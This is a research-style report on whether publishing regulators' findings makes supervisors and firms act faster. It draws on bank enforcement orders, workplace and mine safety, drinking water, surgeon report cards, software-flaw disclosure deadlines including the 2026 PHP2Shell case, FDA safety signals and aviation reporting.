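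That figure is probably too high. Orders issued and lifted before August 1989 left no public notice, so the sample undercounts secret orders. Kleymenova and Tomy went back only four years to limit this problem, because orders typically last two to four years. Some of the increase may also reflect cases that supervisors would once have settled through informal agreements, which do not appear in the data.

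Supervisors also intervened earlier by some measures. After 1989, banks received orders when their capital had fallen less and they had fewer bad loans, though their lending and deposits had usually fallen more steeply by then. These measures show the state of a bank's accounts at the time of the order, but not when an examiner first noticed the problem, so the study cannot directly measure how long supervisors took to act.

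Third, supervisors relied more on figures that outsiders could check. The table compares a bank at the 75th percentile on each measure with one at the 25th. A value of 1 means the two were equally likely to receive an order.

| Measure | Relative chance of an order before the law | Relative chance after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Return on assets | About 1 | 0.76 |
| Non-performing assets | 1.27 | 1.81 |

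Before the law, a well-capitalised bank was almost as likely to receive an order as a thinly capitalised one, once the model allowed for their other features. Afterwards it was little more than half as likely. The size of the shift depends on the sample. According to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, a later version of the study puts the figures for non-performing assets at 1.48 and 1.75, a change only about half as large as in the earlier version.

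Greater reliance on public figures helps when a risk is already visible in a bank's accounts, because ignoring it would embarrass the supervisor. It may not help with a new risk, which usually appears first in information that only examiners see. Goldstein and Sapra warned that supervisors whose actions are public might collect less private information. The results are consistent with that warning but do not prove it, since supervisors could give public figures more weight even if examiners did as much private work as before.

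The orders also became 46% longer on average, and a reader needed 5.5 more years of education to understand them. They contained more numbers but also more boilerplate, so the extra length did not necessarily make them more informative. Kleymenova and Tomy interpret these changes as a sign that supervisors were protecting their reputations.

### Publicity, crisis or new powers

The law came during a banking crisis, when one would expect more orders anyway. It also raised the penalties that supervisors could impose and gave them more resources. Any of these might have increased the number of orders, even if publicity had no effect.

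Kleymenova and Tomy tested the crisis explanation by leaving out the years just after the law and using 1994 to mid-1998 instead. The results were similar. To account for changes in supervisors' attention, they controlled for each bank's distance from the nearest field office and for Agarwal and colleagues' measure of how lenient its state examiners were. The effect of the law remained, but they acknowledge that greater resources could still explain some of it.

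Differences in local newspaper coverage provide a better test of whether publicity mattered. The new penalties applied in every county, but publicity should matter more where there are more newspapers to report an order. In the later version of the study, the researchers measured coverage by the number of newspapers relative to a county's population. In counties with high circulation, Chicago Booth reports, supervisors were 40% more likely to issue orders than before the law, and they intervened 31% faster. The crisis could explain this pattern only if it affected those counties differently after 1989. That is possible, because places with many newspapers may also have different kinds of banks, but it is much less likely than a general rise in orders during a crisis.

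Only about a tenth of orders appeared in the local press. If newspapers explain the difference, supervisors may have been responding to the chance of coverage as much as to coverage itself.

A 1991 law may also explain the greater weight on capital. It required supervisors to take set steps once a bank's capital fell below fixed thresholds, which would tie orders more closely to capital ratios whether or not the orders were published. Dropping the crisis years does not remove this explanation, because the 1994–98 period comes entirely after the law. The newspaper results are therefore better evidence for an effect of publicity than the greater weight on capital is.

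In the 2021 version of *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy report that their findings also hold after accounting for the thrift crisis and competition from thrifts. Publicity probably made supervisors act more often and somewhat sooner, though by much less than the fivefold figure suggests.

### What happened to the banks

Publishing orders reduced banks' deposits. In the three years after an order, total deposits fell 3.2% to 7.0% more at banks with public orders than at banks with secret ones, depending on how the researchers matched the banks.

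A separate comparison found a much larger fall in uninsured deposits, about 25%, at banks with public orders relative to banks with no order. But that figure combines the effect of publicity with the effect of the order itself, which may require a bank to shrink. Insured deposits also fell, by 15%, although insured depositors had little to lose if their bank failed.

Banks with public orders also improved their capital ratios by about 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points more than banks with secret orders, although the difference was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Their asset quality improved by about 0.7 points more.

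Chicago Booth reports that banks with public orders were 36–45% more likely to fail than banks with secret ones, and that they failed nearly nine months earlier. Withdrawals may have destroyed banks that could have recovered. Or publicity may have led banks that were already beyond saving to fail sooner, which would have limited the losses, as the experience of the ninth district suggests. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which banks were still solvent and what each failure cost.

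The way the study found secret orders may also exaggerate the difference. A bank that received a secret order in 1986 and failed in 1988 would have left no termination notice after the law. Many of the worst outcomes under secrecy may therefore be missing from the sample. The later version of the study added some orders from 1983 and 1984, collected by hand from the National Archives. These should reduce the bias, but they cover only two years.

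The 1989 law also does not test Prescott's prediction that publication makes weak banks less candid, because a bank could still confide in its examiner and hope to settle the matter before it led to an order. The study did not measure what banks told examiners, and its results might not apply to a law that made examination reports public.

Enforcement can also hurt people outside the bank. Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues studied severe orders against banks that operated in a single local market in *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions* (2014). Local income growth and the number of businesses fell for a time, and unemployment rose. The study does not separate the effect of publicity from that of the order. But if publication leads supervisors to issue more orders, it will also lead to some of this local harm.

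### Stress tests and European capital requirements

Supervisors have also published their views of large banks that were not under formal orders. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve released stress-test results for 19 large US banking groups and publicly named ten that had to add a total of about $75 billion of capital within six months. Nine of the ten did so by the deadline.

Publication alone does not explain all of this. The Treasury had promised capital to any of the banks that could not raise it privately, so depositors and investors had less reason to run from a bank with a poor result. The Federal Reserve also published results for all 19 groups at once, so there was no similar group with secret results to compare them with. The episode shows that publishing bad news can be safe when there is a credible plan for dealing with it, but it is weaker evidence about publication without such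 a plan.

In January 2020, the European Central Bank first published the additional capital it required of individual banks. These Pillar 2 requirements cover risks that the general capital rules miss or underestimate, so a high figure suggests that supervisors see more risk in a bank. The supervisory scores behind them remained confidential. No run followed, which is some evidence that a supervisor can publish part of its judgement in calm conditions without causing one.

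It is much harder to tell whether publication changed how the banks or their supervisors behaved. Some banks had already disclosed their own requirements. Within two months of publication, the pandemic reached Europe and the central bank relaxed its capital demands, so a simple comparison of 2019 with 2020 would mostly measure the effects of the pandemic.

### The borrowers named in 1932

The US experience of 1932 illustrates the risk of publishing without a plan. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation began lending to banks confidentially in February. On 22 August the Clerk of the House of Representatives, on his own initiative, began publishing partial lists of the borrowers.

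The lists were incomplete, so *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) could compare banks that appeared on them with banks that did not. Depositors withdrew more from the named banks. Banks did not expect the disclosure, so those that had already borrowed could not have avoided the lender to keep their names off the lists. The comparison is therefore more convincing than a simple count of the runs that followed. Anbil concludes that an emergency lender could reduce the stigma of borrowing by never revealing borrowers' names.

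The draft version, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), also reported that the stigma faded for the first banks named after later lists named other banks. This finding deserves less weight because the abstract of the published article omits it. If it is right, some of the harm came from being singled out, and publishing the same information about every bank might do less damage than an occasional leak.

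The result is most relevant to emergency loans during a panic. Federal deposit insurance did not begin until 1934, so most depositors in 1932 had good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. The lists also showed which banks had sought help, but not what was wrong with them or how they planned to recover. By contrast, enforcement orders under the 1989 law state what the bank must fix, and most depositors who see them are insured.

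## Studies of published violations and software flaws

Studies of industries other than banking give clearer evidence on whether publicity leads firms to reduce risks, because news of an unsafe workplace or polluted water cannot start a bank run. In most of these studies, an inspector or a routine test had already found the problem, so they are less informative about risks that nobody has measured.

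### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Each year the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces they regulate. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers could not easily plan around it. An employer with a $41,000 penalty was much more likely to appear in the local news than one with a $39,000 penalty, although their violations were probably about equally bad.

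Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to study how publicity about one employer affected others. In the 2017 draft, press releases reduced violations by 73% at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. Those workplaces also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection. In the published version, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release.

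The size of that effect is less certain than its existence, since the draft equated one press release with 40 or more inspections. The effect is large partly because one release reaches many employers. Johnson's 2022 slides show improvements at workplaces up to 50 km away. OSHA still needed inspections to find the violations it publicized.

Bad publicity led employers to improve only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). This is probably because workers with bargaining power can use the publicity to demand safer conditions. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers, much as bank supervisors responded more to the 1989 publication law where newspaper circulation was high.

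Johnson's result also points to a gap in the research on banks. Kleymenova and Tomy compared banks under public orders with banks under secret ones. If a public order also makes other banks more careful, that comparison misses some of the benefit of publication.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance, that required listed companies to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. They must also notify investors within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger. But the mine-safety regulator had been publishing inspection results on its website since 2000, usually within a day. The law therefore made the information easier for investors to find but did not reveal anything that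 had been secret.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared listed companies' mines with other US mines before and after the law. According to their 2016 working paper, safety citations per hour of inspection fell 11% more at the listed companies' mines, and injuries fell 13% more. Labour productivity also fell, costing about 0.9% of revenue in the coal mines where they could measure it.

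The two groups of mines had followed similar trends in the decade before the law. They had also responded alike to a 2006 safety law, which Congress passed after other fatal accidents and which covered all mines, so public anger over a disaster is unlikely to explain the difference. Minor citations, which companies did not have to report to investors, did not increase, as would be expected if inspectors had gone easier on listed companies by recording serious violations as minor ones.

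Investors seem to have applied some of the pressure. Share prices fell by 0.41% on average when a company announced an imminent danger. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds' holdings also fell after these announcements, by more than twice as much as when the same kind of order appeared only on the regulator's website. A regulator's published findings can therefore have little effect if the people with influence over the firm don't see them.

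### Water reports for customers

Since 1998, US community water suppliers have had to report any violations of drinking-water standards to their customers each year. Suppliers serving up to 500 people need only provide the report on request, while larger ones must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it to every customer.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Having to mail their reports led the larger suppliers to reduce total violations by 30–44%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the study estimated a 40–57% reduction in severe health violations.

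A national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), found a similar effect. It matched suppliers that had to publish with similar ones that did not, and compared how their violations changed after the rule. Publication reduced health-related violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted at least four years. Mailing the report instead of publishing it in a newspaper had no reliable additional effect.

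It is not clear why publication worked, but Baker and colleagues think the most likely reason is that preparing the reports taught suppliers about their own weaknesses. Few suppliers had to worry about losing customers, because almost all are local monopolies and half are publicly owned. The effect also did not vary with customers' income, race or politics, as it might have if political pressure were responsible. If Baker and colleagues are right, a confidential regime might achieve some of the same benefit by making firms write a yearly account of their failures for a supervisor. Testing alone had not been enough, however, since suppliers already had to test their water before 1998.

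Some of the improvement may not be real. In earlier work in Massachusetts, Bennear and others found suppliers timing or choosing their water samples to avoid detecting a violation. Checking for this nationally would have meant collecting paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers. Baker and colleagues did test for another kind of evasion, in which suppliers add more disinfectant to kill microbes and create more harmful by-products, but found no sign of it.

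### Surgeons' report cards

The best-known evidence that publicity can do harm comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass operations in December 1990, and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that are not in any database. A surgeon could therefore improve a published score by operating better or by declining the riskiest patients.

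Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for both responses in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994, comparing New York and Pennsylvania with other states. They included everyone who reached hospital with a heart attack, not just those who had surgery, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives.

In the two states with report cards, bypass patients became about 4–5% less ill on average than elsewhere, judged by their hospital use in the year before surgery. Heart-attack patients did not become less ill. Surgeons did more bypasses, but all the additional operations were on healthier patients. Among sicker patients, who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and the rate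 of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was mixed.

Surgeons' answers support this explanation. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Other researchers had credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care, but they had studied only patients who received surgery. If surgeons turn away the patients most likely to die, the death rate among those they accept will fall even if nobody's care improves. Dranove and colleagues found one benefit, that more of the sickest heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, but still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end soon after publication began, so they could not rule out later gains as hospitals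 improved.

Keeping the scores private might have prevented the harm from patient selection, but perhaps also the improvement in quality. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a review of research, concludes that report cards improve quality and affect which patients surgeons choose only when they are public.

Publicity is most likely to distort behaviour when the firm can change the published number without reducing the risk. Surgeons could choose their patients, and some water suppliers could choose their samples. By contrast, OSHA's inspectors decided what counted as a violation, and employers could not choose which workplaces the inspectors visited. Regulators can limit the distortion by having someone other than the firm do the measuring, and by counting everyone at risk, not only those the firm chose to serve. Both are harder with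 a new risk, since the firm may be the only one able to measure it and may also choose the tests.

### How coordinated disclosure works

The handling of software flaws is the clearest example of combining confidential reporting with public disclosure. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for instance to steal data or take control of a computer. Users need to know about it to protect themselves, but publishing the details before a repair, or patch, exists may help attackers. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and delays publication to allow time for a patch.

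In the older version of this practice, the maker decided when to publish. Security researchers at Google followed it for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Project Zero now sets a deadline, and its current procedure is as follows:

1. The team privately sends the maker a detailed technical description and states that it will publish in 90 days.
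2. Within about a week, it announces that it has reported a flaw in a particular product, without giving the details. Willis (2025) introduced this step as a trial in July 2025, partly so that companies that build the faulty component into their own products know a repair is coming.
3. If the maker releases a patch within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, which gives users time to install it.
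4. If the maker commits to a patch within 14 days after the deadline, the team can allow the extra time. It then publishes the details by day 120 at the latest.
5. Otherwise it publishes on day 90, even though no patch exists.

If attackers are already using a flaw, Google shortens the deadline to seven days. If the maker refuses to repair a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details without waiting. Project Zero has granted 10 extensions in about 2,100 cases. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors.

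Other coordinators leave more room for judgement. CERT/CC, a long-established US centre that handles reports of software flaws, lists reasons to delay publication, including good-faith progress by the maker and a threat to critical infrastructure. This flexibility may prevent harm in a particular case, but it makes the deadline less credible to the next maker who wants more time.

### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

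Makers fix most flaws by Project Zero's deadline. By 29 July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without an available patch, so it counts 95.5% as fixed in time. Since February 2015, when the team began allowing a 14-day extension, makers have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. These totals appear to leave out flaws that makers declined to fix. Schoen (2022) counted 14 of those among the 376 flaws the team reported from 2019 to 2021.

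Makers might have repaired many of the flaws within 90 days without a deadline, so a high success rate does not show that the deadline caused the repairs. Earlier repairs were slower, which suggests that the deadline helped, but software companies also improved in other ways over the same period. Project Zero reports that one company responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

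Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated the effect of publication more directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Using records from CERT/CC and a public database of flaws, they found that disclosure made a software maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A maker that would otherwise fix 4% of its outstanding flaws each week would fix about 10% after disclosure. This evidence is weaker than Johnson's comparison around a cutoff because the people who find flaws do not choose at random which ones to publish.

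Deadlines can also redirect effort instead of increasing it. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of those without deadlines. If the other flaws were more dangerous, users may have ended up less safe, even as the team's own figures improved.

Its public tracker for 2026, *Reporting Transparency*, shows how much makers differ in speed. On 3 November it listed 57 resolved reports, of which 19 had taken under 30 days and 18 had taken 70 days or more. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, resolved all five of their flaws in 31 days or less. Imagination, a chip designer, took 84 to 101 days to resolve the four in its graphics software. The deadline probably matters most to slow makers such as Imagination, since the Linux developers finished long before it. The list makes repairs look somewhat faster than they are, because slow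 repairs to recently reported flaws are not yet on it.

Six more flaws were past their deadline and still had no fix. Five were in Android or Pixel products from Google, which sets the deadline through Project Zero. Project Zero had reported the oldest of them 231 days earlier. The threat of publication evidently does not guarantee a fix.

Willis points out that users are not safe until they install the patch, which may be long after the maker releases it. For most of the resolved flaws, the tracker lists "unknown" as the date when the first user's device was protected. The time to a patch is therefore an incomplete measure of timely action.

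### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a website's server without logging in.

One of the flaws had come up during a security audit in 2024, but work on a repair stopped and restarted over many months. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports how the PHP Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports the language, explained the delay. Every possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing websites, and the security team, which worked by consensus, feared choosing the wrong one. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood the code had other duties.

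AI made fixing the flaw more urgent. According to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, the security firm Calif audited PHP in 2026 under an OpenAI programme and asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working attack. Calif had used AI to help turn bugs that had seemed impossible to exploit into attacks that could have affected more than two-thirds of the web, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. PHP's developers then prepared patches in secret and set a date for publication.

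Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that details of the vulnerabilities leaked one day early. Chainguard, a software security company, also released patches to its customers before the agreed date. A patch can show attackers where the flaw is, so releasing one early is close to publishing the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the decision, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up.

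Other accounts suggest that attackers may have known earlier. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the release. If these accounts are right, the secrecy had begun to fail before the leak, and waiting for the agreed date was riskier than the developers knew.

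On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether they had installed it. Whittaker judges that they largely averted a wave of mass attacks. This does not establish how large the danger was, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

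The response was slow but timely. Auditors detected one flaw in 2024, and its developers repaired it about two years later, though apparently before the main harm. The patches came less than three months after the alarm in August. Confidential reporting had failed to produce a decision while the danger was only theoretical, but it worked quickly once someone had demonstrated an attack.

A publication deadline in 2024 might have forced the team to choose an imperfect repair. It might also have revealed a flaw in most of the world's websites before a repair existed. But nobody knew how to exploit the flaw in 2024, so publishing then would probably have been safer than publishing in 2026.

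### When AI finds the flaws

The PHP case weakens one of Project Zero's arguments for publishing flaws that have no patch. The team argues that publication helps attackers little because turning a typical report into a working attack takes a lot of skill and effort. AI reduces that effort. It also makes keeping an old flaw secret less safe, since an attacker with the same tools may find it independently. Shorter deadlines would give attackers less time to find a flaw while it is secret, but if developers could not keep up, more flaws would be published before a patch exists, and attackers could use those reports.

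Developers may not be able to keep up with the reports, because a deadline gives them a reason to work faster but no extra staff. Suppose a small team receives 40 serious reports a month, many of them from AI, and can repair only 10. Once the first deadlines have passed, a strict 90-day rule would make about 30 unrepaired flaws public every month. Extending the deadline to 180 days would only delay this. The team would need more developers, AI tools that repair flaws as well as find them, or a way to put the most dangerous reports first.

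The PHP Foundation sees its own delay similarly. In Constantin (2026), *A structural failure*, it asks the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work. Banks and drug companies usually have to pay for the repairs their supervisors demand, but much of the web depends on software whose developers have no budget for repairs.

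## How long supervisors take to act on what they know

Google's Project Zero can report how long each repair took because it records every flaw it finds. Bank supervisors keep similar records confidentially, and official audits of them cover problems that banks corrected as well as those that ended in failure.

A supervisor has to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and enforce that decision until the risk has fallen. Action is timely only if

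N + D + E < H,

where N, D and E are the delays in noticing, deciding and enforcing, and H is the time from the first evidence to the main harm. If the harm would come after 24 months, and the supervisor takes six months to notice the problem and nine to decide what to do, nine months remain for the repair. Publicity may shorten one of these delays without affecting the others.

### How long bank findings stay open

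In *Federal Reserve and FDIC Should Address Weaknesses in Their Process for Escalating Supervisory Concerns* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed almost 19,000 findings. Three agencies had issued them between January 2018 and May 2023. Many were still open when the records ended, so an average of the closed ones would have left out the slowest. The GAO instead used a life table, which actuaries use to estimate lifespans. For example, if 60% of findings stay open through their first year, and half of those stay open through their second, 30% last at least two years.

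| Agency and type of finding | Number issued | Closed within 2 years | Closed in 2–3 years | Closed in 3–4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 6,775 | 72% | 12% | 4% |
| Federal Reserve | 6,866 | 72% | 15% | 8% |
| FDIC, larger or more complex banks | 3,793 | 80% | 14% | 2% |
| FDIC, other banks (serious findings since July 2020) | 1,553 | 89% | 6% | – |

The OCC generally closed its findings within 12 to 18 months, but about 12% stayed open for more than four years. The differences between agencies may be due as much to what they count as to how fast they work. The FDIC, for example, leaves its milder recommendations out of its figure for smaller banks.

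A finding may remain open because examiners are still checking the remedy, and they can require temporary safeguards in the meantime. The figures also count minor and serious weaknesses equally. But they measure time only from when the supervisor issues the finding, which may be months after an examiner first saw the problem. At one large bank, the Federal Reserve sent only 89 of 160 letters and reports within its target of 60 days from the end of the examination. The late ones missed the target by a median of 28 days.

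### Why supervisors are slow to escalate

Confidential escalation can work well. In one case the GAO considered timely, OCC examiners criticised a small bank's handling of risk and returned about three months later to examine its financial technology business. They took informal action and required a safety plan. When the next annual examination found that the bank had not kept to the plan and was still growing aggressively, the OCC took formal action. In its sample of OCC cases, the GAO found none where the agency failed to escalate when its own criteria called for it. Even so, about 9% of the OCC's findings from 2018 were still open in May 2023, and only about half of those were linked to an enforcement action.

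The Federal Reserve had no deadline for complex enforcement actions. It downgraded one large bank in June 2022 but took informal action only about ten months later. An earlier GAO report, *More Timely Escalation of Supervisory Action Needed* (2024), found that the Federal Reserve's escalation procedures were often unclear, and that supervisors had known of numerous problems at two banks since 2018 but issued no enforcement order before both failed in 2023.

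Examiners may also lack a rule to enforce. Much of what the Federal Reserve expected of banks' boards and managers was only guidance, which it does not enforce. Federal Reserve officials told the GAO that ordinary findings were enough to address poor management, and that they could already act against any unsafe practice. The GAO was not persuaded, because the Federal Reserve had found many management weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank without acting forcefully. The OCC has had enforceable standards for large banks since 2014, and its examiners said these helped.

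Part of the problem at the FDIC was that headquarters could not easily see when the same weakness was appearing at several banks, because the agency had no central record of its milder recommendations. Examiners at two of the four FDIC-supervised banks covered by the GAO's interviews also said managers had changed or deleted findings without consulting them.

Supervisors must act once a bank's capital falls below the thresholds in the 1991 law. But capital is a late warning because it falls only after the bank records losses, and poor controls may not cause losses for years. The GAO has proposed earlier triggers, such as weak management or a shortage of ready cash, since 1991. It raised the idea again in 2011, but regulators did not adopt it, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). Congress also told the Federal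 Reserve to write an early-intervention rule by January 2012. The Federal Reserve proposed one in 2012 but had not finished it by November 2024.

Officials had reasons for caution. If falling below a cash requirement brought automatic penalties, banks might hoard the cash they are supposed to use in an emergency. If a trigger depended on market prices, traders might push prices past it on purpose.

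Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness*, reviewed research on these questions for the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors. They conclude that early intervention works best when it comes well before a bank breaches a threshold, and when supervisors have discretion backed by formal rules. Automatic triggers limit the damage a hesitant supervisor can do, but discretion is more useful for a new risk that no trigger covers. They also find that sanctions reduce risk at the punished bank and deter other banks, although imposing them requires a lot of staff and legal work. A credible plan for closing failed banks makes forbearance less likely, as one would expect if supervisors delay because they fear the consequences of a closure.

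Future audits may show shorter delays even if banks correct their problems no faster. The OCC and FDIC's joint rule, proposed in October 2025 and in force from November 2026, narrowed what examiners may cite as a finding. The OCC findings that stayed open longest mainly concerned commercial lending, governance and information technology. Examiners may now have to record some governance and technology concerns as untracked "observations", so these slow cases would drop out of the statistics. With fewer findings to follow up, examiners might also deal with the rest more quickly. To tell whether delays had really shortened, an auditor would need to count the observations too.

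### How quickly the FDA resolves safety signals

The FDA has to list possible safety signals publicly, so anyone can check how it handles them. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the *BMJ*, followed the 603 signals that the FDA listed from its adverse-event database between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, including 93% of those that were at least three years old but only 41 of the 204 newer ones. Even the newest had been public for about two years by then, so the FDA often takes more than two years to decide. The law sets no strict deadline for resolving signals, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*.

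Of the resolved signals, 322 (78%) led to regulatory action. In 319 cases this included a change to the drug's label, and in 59 the FDA issued a public communication. A label change reduces the risk only if doctors or patients act on it.

It is also unclear how often the FDA was right. The researchers looked for published studies on 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant research on 57 signals that the FDA had resolved, but that research supported the agency's action in only 17 cases. The FDA may have relied on unpublished evidence, or it may have acted on too little. Outsiders could see the signal and the decision, but often not enough of the evidence to tell which.

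Daily publication of adverse-event reports, which the FDA began in 2025, mainly helps outsiders to notice problems. One common method is to compare how often an event appears in reports on one drug and in reports on all others:

ratio = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)].

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the event, b is the number of other reports on that drug, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If 20 of every 1,000 reports on a drug mention liver failure, compared with 5 in 1,000 for other drugs, the ratio is 4. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, which reviews nine studies that used the FDA's data, notes that such ratios reflect people's reporting habits as well as the drug's effects. A news story about liver failure could prompt more reports and raise the ratio even if no more patients were falling ill.

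### From the first reported harm to withdrawal

Regulators and manufacturers have often taken years after the first report of harm to withdraw a drug. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched the medical literature and regulators' records worldwide for the dates of the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal in any country.

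| Interval | Median, all 462 drugs | Median, drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Drugs whose harms were reported sooner were not withdrawn any sooner after the first report. Among drugs launched after 1960, the delay between report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten over time, even though the method should have made it look shorter for newer drugs. The data ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about nine years.

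Deaths did not always bring a quick response either. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), an earlier study by the same researchers, covered 95 drugs withdrawn after reports of deaths and examined the delay for the 81 launched after 1950. Regulators or manufacturers withdrew 38% of these within a year of the first reported death, but 47% stayed on sale for more than two years. Delays had not shortened in 60 years. Most of the reports came from physicians and appeared in print, so secrecy cannot explain all of the delay.

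Some of these delays were reasonable. A single death rarely proves that a drug was responsible, and the longest delay, 56 years, was for phenobarbital, which doctors also valued as a treatment for epilepsy. Both studies also include only withdrawn drugs, so they leave out drugs that a warning made safe enough to keep and dangerous drugs that stayed on the market.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

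In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976 because NASA can't punish pilots. A pilot or controller sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard. NASA's analysts remove the names, alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and add many of the accounts to a public database.

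The immunity does not stop the FAA from recording a violation it learns of from another source, but it does prevent a fine or licence suspension if the person reported the incident within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the person must have had no violation in the previous five years.

The system is well suited to small fixes, such as correcting a confusing chart or a misleading runway sign. Its effect on accident numbers is hard to measure because nobody can identify the crashes that a correction prevented. Immunity encourages people to report hazards but does not require anyone to remove them.

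### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its advice, found that the helicopter route ran too close to the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter following the Potomac's eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on that approach.

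The FAA already had data showing the danger. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025, and within 500 feet in 348 of those encounters. One of the clusters of encounters was around the crash site.

The FAA's rules required it to review helicopter routes every year, but it could not produce any record of having done so. A contractor who spent nine months checking the tower's work raised concerns with the tower's manager about conflicts on the helicopter routes. BoltFlight's *FAA ignored longstanding warnings on Reagan National flight paths* dates the first warning to 2013. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the causes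 of the collision included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. Poor data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others also contributed.

Years of near misses had made the danger seem normal. Controllers were used to "making it work" with heavy traffic, and relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes replied to a traffic warning before he had spotted the aircraft, if he knew it was far away. Automatic alerts were so common that they were easy to discount. Earlier research had estimated that 81–87% of such alerts were a nuisance. In the half hour before the crash, an alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions.

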